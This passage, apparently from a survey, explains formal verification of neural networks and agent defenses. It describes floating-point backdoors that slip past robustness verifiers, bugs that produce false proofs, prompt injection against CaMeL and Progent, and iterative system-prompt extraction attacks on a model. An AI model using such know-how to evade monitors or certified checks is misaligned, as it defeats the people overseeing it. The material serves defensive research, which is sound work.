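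The hardest of the three to detect adds 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³. Adding from left to right gives 512. If the computer instead starts with 2⁵³ and then adds the ones, rounding discards each 1 and the final result is 0. A verifier that calculates only from left to right gets 512 and misses the 0. Careful verifiers round their bounds outward, which guarantees that the bounds contain the exact answer, but not that they contain the answer from every possible order.

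Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten missed the precision-based backdoor and the hardest of the three order-based ones. All ten caught the easiest order-based backdoor, and six missed the third. The precision-based backdoor worked in practice. The hardest order-based one never activated in any of the eight combinations of software, hardware and batch size the researchers tried, so it shows a gap in the proofs but is not yet a practical attack.

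### Making the proof match the computer

One solution is to include rounding in the certificate. A Lipschitz certifier normally checks that the lead of the top class is greater than L·ε, the most that the lead can fall within the certified radius. Murray first subtracts D, a proven limit on how much rounding can change the result anywhere in that radius:

lead − D > L·ε.

Suppose the lead is 0.5 and L·ε is 0.45. The ordinary check succeeds, but if D is 0.1, the new one fails.

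The table shows how much this lowers certified accuracy in 32-bit arithmetic. GPUPoly is an older verifier that also allows for rounding. It uses a different perturbation set, so the useful comparison is between the two columns for each tool. Fashion MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

| Data | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
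| Digits | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |

Murray deliberately undercounted GPUPoly's rounding errors, so GPUPoly's true 32-bit results would be lower. In 64-bit arithmetic, neither tool lost any certified accuracy. On the deliberately altered networks, Murray's method certifies nothing, which is safe but not very useful. The method also assumes standard rounding rules, which special processor routines can break. A proof assistant has checked the mathematics, but the certifier is an ordinary Python program that has not been checked this way.

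Another solution is to verify the program that will actually run. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example of what this could catch. The function SoftSign,

x / (1 + |x|),

never decreases as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 when x is slightly larger, at about 15.000003. A monotone network that uses SoftSign could therefore violate its guarantee by a tiny amount.

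Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 neural-network problems written in C, with up to 170,000 parameters and correct answers known in advance. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no answer to the rest. With more than one wrong answer for every four correct ones, they aren't reliable enough to verify neural networks. They also couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. The tools have improved over the years, though not steadily.

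A third option is to quantize the network, which means restricting its weights and signals to multiples of fixed steps. If every product of a weight and a signal is a multiple of 0.01, the exact sum of those products is too. As long as the computer's total error stays below 0.005, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of 0.01 gives the exact value, whatever the order of the additions. The verifier and the deployed network then compute the same function. Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had studied robust training and verification much less for quantized networks than for ordinary ones.

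Developers can also keep the network's environment fixed. Szász and colleagues explain that interval bounds are sound for a deployed network if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rules and order of operations as the network. The proof then applies only to that environment, so someone has to repeat it if a new batch size or library update changes the order of the additions.

### Mistakes in verifiers

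A verifier is a complicated program, and its bugs can produce false proofs even when rounding plays no part. For the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues list eight of the thirteen tools as having incorrect results or missing counterexamples in the main track:

| Tool | Problems settled | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
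| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

Agate is an early, unfinished tool. The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had no such results.

The last column combines different kinds of failure. Reporting a violation without a valid counterexample is much less dangerous than reporting a false proof. The competition report doesn't separate the two or give their causes.

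A tool with no recorded errors could still have produced false proofs that nobody noticed. For example, in the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs of every property in a set of problems about small vision transformers, and no other tool could refute any of them. The results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an outside solver that Marabou used (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, *SoundnessBench*, 2024).

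Zhou and colleagues made it easier to detect such errors by building networks with known counterexamples. They chose a point near the edge of each perturbation set and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while using adversarial training to make the network answer correctly everywhere else in the set. They then ran strong attacks, including projected gradient descent with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded any planted counterexample the attacks found.

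This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks, each with 10 to 75 inputs. A verifier that reports a property as proven when it has a planted counterexample must have a bug. Zhou and colleagues also included properties with no planted counterexample, so that developers couldn't assume every property was false.

The benchmark exposed errors in three verifiers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT reported false proofs for some networks with average pooling, a layer that slides a small window over an image and replaces each patch with its average. Both verifiers computed bounds with the same library, which treated the window as always moving by exactly its own width. When the window moved by a different distance, the library gave wrong bounds without a warning. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

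The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29 false proofs, including 19 of the 20 for vision transformers. Its developers suspected a problem in how it worked with the optimizer Gurobi but did not yet know the exact cause.

The library bug also weakens the common argument that a proof can be trusted because several tools confirm it. Two verifiers can contain the same error if they share code or if their developers misunderstood a layer in the same way.

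The 2025 competition included a version of this test, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team. Kaulen and colleagues report that every problem in it had a counterexample, so any claimed proof was probably the result of a bug. A tool can still pass by answering "unknown" every time, and the test can only find bugs in the kinds of layer it includes.

Ladner and colleagues also had to deal with rounding when they checked counterexamples in 2026. Besides applying the stricter rules described earlier, they ran each submitted input on a CPU with a fixed version of the same software. This makes the competition's decisions repeatable, but they acknowledge that an input extremely close to the boundary may be a counterexample on one computer and not on another.

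In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues would like tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check. This would catch many verifier bugs, but rounding in the deployed network would still be a problem. Murray's false certificates came from a certifier that was itself formally verified.

### Changes outside the specification

Many ordinary changes to a picture fall outside the usual specifications. Take a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.16 on a color image of 32 by 32 pixels, the radius in the earlier example of randomized smoothing. Several small changes exceed it:

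- Turning one pixel from black to white changes three color values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.7.
- A white sticker of five by five pixels on a black background changes 75 values, a distance of about 8.7.
- Moving a sharp vertical edge between black and white by one pixel changes 96 values, a distance of about 9.8.

Rotating a picture moves its edges, so even a small rotation can go far beyond the certified radius. The network may well handle the rotated picture correctly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

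Developers can write a new specification for some of these changes. For rotation, the input could be an angle between −10° and 10°, and an extra first layer would compute the rotated picture. The verifier would then have only one input to split, although computing a rotation is more complicated than adding a small number to each pixel.

Stickers are harder to verify against because a five-by-five sticker can go in 784 places on this image, and in each place its 75 color values can range from black to white. Separate proofs for rotation and for stickers would still not cover a rotated picture with a sticker on it.

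An attacker can also create an input that receives a certificate even though the network's answer is wrong. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein demonstrated this in *Breaking Certified Defenses* (2020). Their attack makes a large but natural-looking change to an image, moving it so far into the wrong class that all nearby images get the same wrong answer.

Suppose a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 correctly labels a picture "dog" with a lead of 0.5. By the formula given earlier, the certified radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. An attacker then changes the picture by a distance of 5. It still shows a dog, but the network now labels it "cat" with a lead of 2. The altered picture has a certified radius of 2/√2, or about 1.41, which is four times that of the original.

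Both certificates are true. Every picture within 0.35 of the original gets the label "dog", and every picture within 1.41 of the altered one gets the label "cat". But a system that accepts only inputs with a large certified radius would reject the correct answer and accept the wrong one. Such a filter is useful against small changes near the decision boundary, but it doesn't check whether an answer is right.

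### When the correct answer changes

A larger certified radius isn't always better, because the perturbation set may include pictures that belong to another class. In the extreme case, an attacker who can change every pixel value by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, can turn any picture into the same uniform gray. A network that was robust at this radius on both a cat and a dog would have to label the gray picture both "cat" and "dog".

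Conflicts also arise at smaller budgets, as with the CIFAR-10 images mentioned earlier that no longer fit their labels after changes of at most 8/255.

A network can fail by giving the same answer when the answer ought to change, which researchers call excessive invariance. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues argue that making a network less sensitive to small changes can make it more vulnerable to errors of excessive invariance. A verifier that checks only local robustness can't detect these errors, because that property requires the answer to stay the same.

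The same flaw can make a verifier report errors that people wouldn't consider errors. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, shows a handwritten 0 that the verifier α,β-CROWN altered until the network classified it as a 6. The altered digit does look like a 6, so either answer is reasonable.

To estimate how common this is, they replaced human experts with a panel of other classifiers, nine for digits and thirteen for CIFAR-10. They accepted a label as reasonable if about 30% of the panel chose it. By this test, about 6% of the counterexamples for three digit-recognition networks (190 of 3,320) were not real errors. For three CIFAR-10 networks, the share was about 3%.

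Afzal and colleagues then checked the panel's decisions by hand for one digit network. They judged that 79 of the network's 695 counterexamples (about 11%, although the paper gives 12.86%) were not real errors. The panel had classified only 48 that way, and 13 of those were real errors.

Next, they changed the property so that the network could give any label the panel considered reasonable for the original image. In a new run on the same network and images, only 22 of 682 counterexamples (3.2%) were not real errors. But the verifier proved only 307 images robust, up from 294. For most of the ambiguous digits, it found another change that led to a plainly wrong answer. The strict property had exaggerated some errors but had rarely made a robust network look vulnerable. These networks had no adversarial training, so the share could be different for more robust ones.

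### Which gaps better tools can close

Better engineering can close most of the gap between a proof and the deployed program. For a small network on fixed hardware, such as an aircraft controller, a manufacturer could use 64-bit arithmetic, fix the order of operations and require a proof that a separate program can check. This would be much harder for a large model on shared graphics processors, where operators choose batch sizes and libraries for speed.

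The choice of property is a different kind of problem, because a verifier cannot detect when a specification omits stickers or includes pictures whose correct label has changed. Developers must find these errors by attacking verified networks with changes outside the specification and by asking experts to examine the counterexamples. They can then correct the specification and run the verifier again. This is another cycle of attack and patching, and it has no obvious end, because nobody can list every possible change to a network's inputs.

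## Can the software around a model be verified instead?

Ordinary code can limit what an agent does even when an attacker controls what its language model writes. The developer treats the model as unreliable and puts a program between it and its tools. The program checks each action the model requests and blocks any that break a rule. A proof then has to cover only the program and its rules, not the model's billions of parameters.

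Retraining makes prompt injection less likely to succeed, but attackers who keep trying may still get through. A rule in code that forbids payments to unknown accounts blocks such a payment on the hundredth attempt just as it does on the first.

Security engineers call such a program a reference monitor. The idea dates from 1972 and has three requirements: every action must pass through the monitor, attackers must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough to verify.

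### How CaMeL handles a request

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this idea to agents in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, builds on Simon Willison's proposal to divide an agent between two language models. The privileged model plans the work from the user's request and never receives outside material, which goes to a quarantined model that can't use any tools.

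Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through an example from the DeepMind paper. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
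2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the notes and labels them with their source and with the people who may read them.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns an address and a name. The interpreter labels both as derived from the notes.
4. The interpreter fetches the document, which gets its own label.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a rule to the labels, such as "send only to a trusted recipient". If the rule doesn't allow the action, CaMeL can ask the user to approve it.

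An attacker who adds text to the notes can't make the program forward the user's mail or delete files, because the program contains no such step and the quarantined model can't add one. The added text could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, which was the weakness of Willison's original design. In CaMeL, the false address keeps its label, so the rule in step 5 stops the message or asks the user whether to send it.

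Planted text can still corrupt content. It could make the quarantined model return the wrong document name, and Bob would then receive that document if the rules allow him to read it. If the user had asked for a summary of the notes, the summary could be false. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that CaMeL's designers explicitly left this kind of harm out of their goals.

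*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) states the guarantee as a theorem about a small programming language for agents. The property is called noninterference. If t is the trusted data and u the untrusted data, then

trusted results of run(t, u) = trusted results of run(t, u′), for every u and u′.

This has the same form as local robustness, f(x′) = f(x), but the perturbation set contains every possible text. The theorem can cover all of them because it guarantees nothing about untrusted results. In the paper's example, an agent takes an address from an email and sends a reminder to it. An injected instruction can't change the reminder's subject or body, which come from the plan, but the address remains untrusted.

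### What CaMeL costs

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for o3 without a defense. No injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) also reports that CaMeL was much slower than defenses that only filter text or add to the prompt, partly because the privileged model has to write whole programs.

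CaMeL can reduce the number of completed tasks much more with a weaker model. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. CaMeL completed 49 tasks. In 22 others the plan ran but didn't do what the user wanted, and CaMeL's rules blocked most or all of the rest. A real user could have approved some of the blocked actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, expects this reduction to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

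Better models won't remove the work that CaMeL gives to people. Someone has to write and update the rules, and users who see too many approval requests may start accepting all of them. Some tasks also require outside text to determine an action. If a user asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting it proposes to the calendar, the agent has to let the sender influence the calendar. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem, because nobody has a general account of which tasks of this kind can be made secure.

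Developers can avoid the problem by building agents that do less. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organizations that recommends this approach. The paper's designs make agents more secure by preventing them from solving arbitrary tasks.

The guarantee also depends on correct labels. CaMeL trusts whatever the user types, so the labels are wrong if someone tricks the user into pasting an attacker's text. The CaMeL paper also shows that private facts can leak through the way a program behaves, even when no labeled value goes to the wrong place.

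### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL applies its rules just before each action, so it may reject a plan after completing most of the work. Its rules also can't easily require something to happen later. Nikolaou and colleagues added a step that verifies the whole plan before it runs.

Their system, CaMeLoT, turns the plan into a finite set of states, with arrows to every state that could come next. A model checker, a program that examines all possible paths through such a diagram, then tests rules like this one:

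AG(the agent sends a message ⇒ the recipient is trusted).

AG means "in every state on every path". CaMeLoT ranks sources from most to least trusted: the plan's own text, the user, outside tools and the quarantined model. A value that combines several sources gets the rank of the least trusted one.

One example plan reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and sends him a message. The plan has five states: a start, three actions and an end. The address comes from the quarantined model, so the rule fails at the third action. The checker returns the path to that action as a counterexample, and the privileged model uses it to rewrite the plan before any tool runs.

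CaMeLoT treats a loop in a plan as if it could repeat any number of times. It may therefore reject a safe plan, much as a loose bound can stop a verifier from proving a true property of a network.

CaMeLoT can check 22 of the 28 security rules that CaMeL uses for AgentDojo. The other six depend at least partly on facts available only while the plan runs, such as who can currently read a file, so CaMeL still has to enforce them.

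Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts. One requires the agent to resolve or escalate every ticket it opens. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans that broke these rules, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that are hard to express in CaMeL, so the result shows that CaMeLoT can enforce more kinds of rule, but not that it resists attackers better.

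### An adaptive test of Progent

Researchers have mostly tested defenses outside the model against fixed attacks, and Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their adaptive tests. Narisetty and colleagues propose a test protocol for CaMeL and similar systems. It includes false labels, attacks optimized against the monitor, and attempts to get users to approve harmful actions.

The researchers have carried out only a small part of this plan. They tested one defense, Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of rules. A language model writes the rules and can loosen them during a task, so they wrote one attack by hand to influence that model. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and ran each task three times.

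| Measure | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attacks that succeed, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attacks that succeed, office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks that succeed, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

On average, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure may be due to a weak attack. In banking, the adaptive attack did about twice as well as the standard one. This rise is larger than the standard deviation of either figure, although the researchers dismiss it as within one standard deviation. The office results don't show whether Progent works, because the agent ignored the planted instructions even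 without a defense.

Progent also required about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is developing security tools of this kind, and their results are not peer-reviewed. They did not test CaMeL, optimized attacks, or attacks that use only actions the rules permit. The automated search by Ma and colleagues, described earlier, also failed to raise the attack success rate against Progent, which gives the result some independent support.

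### Output checks in application code

Code can also check what a model writes before anyone sees it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three made-up secrets in a system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. A second language model tried to extract the secrets with ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds, using the results of each round to improve the next. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

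Four defenses relied on the model to protect itself, for example by telling it never to reveal credentials or by marking the user's text as untrusted. All four eventually allowed a near-complete leak, the first in round 49 and the last in round 277. A fifth defense, which screened the user's messages with fixed patterns and a language model, failed in round 39. None of the five had leaked so badly in the first 25 rounds, and a test that short would have made them look much better.

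The defense that worked was a filter that blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, both with the filter alone and with all the defenses combined. The total number of attacks is unclear, because they describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter and the program that counts leaks both look for exact pieces of the system prompt. The filter would therefore already have blocked any answer that would count as a leak. A reworded leak would pass the filter and go uncounted, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The filter does guarantee that certain strings never appear in an answer, but the answer could still give away the secret, which is what people care about preventing.

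A stronger guarantee is available for credentials. Deep and colleagues recommend keeping them out of the prompt and letting separate software use them on the model's behalf. A model that never receives a password can't reveal it in any wording. The study doesn't cover agents' actions. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells testing for AI systems.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

CaMeL's rules concern tool calls, but a permitted tool call can still cause harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose proving properties of what an AI system does to the world. Their approach has three parts:

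- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the car's parts, the road, the weather and the behavior of other road users. The specification would be a set of driving rules. While the car drives, monitors would check whether conditions still match the world model. If they don't, a simpler backup system would take over and follow a smaller set of essential safety rules.

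The proposal doesn't depend on how developers build the AI system or on whether anyone understands its inner workings. The verifier can check each output before it takes effect, as CaMeL's interpreter checks each action.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of their guarantees. Automated red-teaming is at level 4. They consider a guarantee strong only from level 8, where testers can calculate how much of the input space they haven't covered. Level 9 requires a proven limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check.

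They compare current AI testing to bridge building before engineers had a good theory of it. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, while fewer than 0.4% of modern bridges fail per decade. The comparison supports developing better theory, but it was much clearer what a bridge had to do than it is what a general AI assistant has to do.

### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

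*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) had already argued that nobody can prove that an agent's actions will have good consequences. Physical theories are incomplete, small errors in chaotic systems grow quickly, and models of human behavior are much less reliable than models of physics.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a guarantee that covers n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

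(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million, this is 99% for 10,000 steps but 37% for a million. A system that acts for a long time therefore needs an extremely accurate model or frequent new proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and shutting it down safely if the verifier can't renew the approval.

To model people, they suggest listing everything a person might do, without predicting what the person will choose. The verifier must then prove that the system is safe in every case. This avoids false confidence about human behavior, but the longer the list, the fewer useful actions the verifier can approve. A chatbot could hardly give any advice if its designers had to assume that users might do anything with it.

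They also argue that an AI system powerful enough to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This reply is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict only one route to harm, while a safety proof has to cover all of them. A system could also predict the world well without giving people a model they can inspect.

Their last reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators could examine and challenge them.

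### Whether anyone can specify harm

Jilk uses the rule "never kill a human" as an example. A list of forbidden methods of killing will always be incomplete, and "do not cause a human's death" still leaves the difficulty of defining "cause". Dalrymple and colleagues agree that harm is hard to define, and that a measurable substitute may stop matching what people mean once a capable system optimizes for it.

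They recommend starting with properties that are easier to state. For example, engineers can require that a car keep its distance from anything in its path, even though nobody can completely define what a pedestrian looks like. Other examples are that a computer provably admits nobody without the right credentials and that a sensor erases its keys if someone tampers with it. Developers could also use AI systems to propose specifications and look for cases where two of them disagree.

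The proposal allows specifications to use neural networks to recognize concepts that nobody can define in logic. A car's specification might include the rule "never hit a person" and use a network to identify people. But that network could have adversarial examples of its own. The proof would then show only that the car never hits anything the network recognizes as a person, so the specification would have the same problem that verification was meant to solve.

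Jilk makes a similar criticism of systems that separate high-level decisions from perception and movement. A proof about the decisions shows that the system has good intentions, but the harm may come from perception or movement, which the proof leaves out.

### What theory rules out

Jilk also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether the agent always follows a given set of rules. The proof uses Rice's theorem, a general result about programs, but a simpler argument shows why.

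For any program q, one can build an agent that runs one step of q in each cycle, behaves well while q is running, and breaks a rule if q stops. This agent is safe exactly when q runs forever. A verifier that classified every agent correctly could therefore determine which programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

The theorem rules out a verifier that is both sound and complete for all agents. It still allows a sound verifier that sometimes returns "unknown", and developers can still design a particular agent to be easy to verify. Jilk accepts that people can prove by hand that some agents are safe, such as one that never does anything.

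Jilk also describes a "governor" that compares each proposed action with the rules and replaces any forbidden action with an allowed one. Developers would have to verify the governor only once, even if the agent kept learning, but they would still need rules that a program can apply. He expects trouble with rules about building new agents, because the governor would have to determine whether a new agent would behave acceptably. Requiring every new agent to have the same governor might avoid this problem, but would limit the kinds of agent the first one could build.

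Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a broader limit. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Let x record one interaction, with the input, the output and the policy, and let P(x) mean that the output follows the policy. Hasan proves that for any sound proof system and any large enough n, no x has a proof of the combined statement

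P(x) and K(x) > n.

Suppose such a proof existed. A short program could search through all proofs until it found one of this form, then print its x. The program needs only a fixed number of bits plus roughly log n bits to store n. For large n, this total is less than n, so K(x) would be less than n, which contradicts the statement.

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the interactions that follow the policy once their complexity passes some limit. The theorem doesn't support this, because it concerns proofs that an interaction x both follows the policy and has complexity K(x) > n, while a verifier only has to prove that x follows the policy. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that K(x) > n has no proof for large n, whatever the policy is.

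If the policy is that a car's stopping distance must be shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle, a program can compare those two numbers however long and irregular the rest of the record is. Hasan's own recommendation to attach a proof of P(x) to each interaction also relies on such proofs existing.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research on these ideas through a program that Dalrymple launched. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the program's thesis, the program's original aim in early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields.

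The program has since narrowed its focus. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it moved away from its original plan for one technical area and expanded its work on mathematical tools for proving that systems are safe. In a later update, ARIA says it will apply these tools to cybersecurity because of the rapid progress of frontier AI. Nora Ammann now directs the program, and Dalrymple has become its technical advisor. ARIA has an open call for further proposals, which it reviews quarterly, but it expects to fund only a small number of projects this way.

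Cybersecurity is easier to prove things about than some of the examples in the 2024 paper, such as household robots, medical diagnosis and stabilizing the climate. A program's behavior follows from its code and the computer that runs it, and researchers can often describe both exactly. They still have to specify what the program should do and what an attacker can access.
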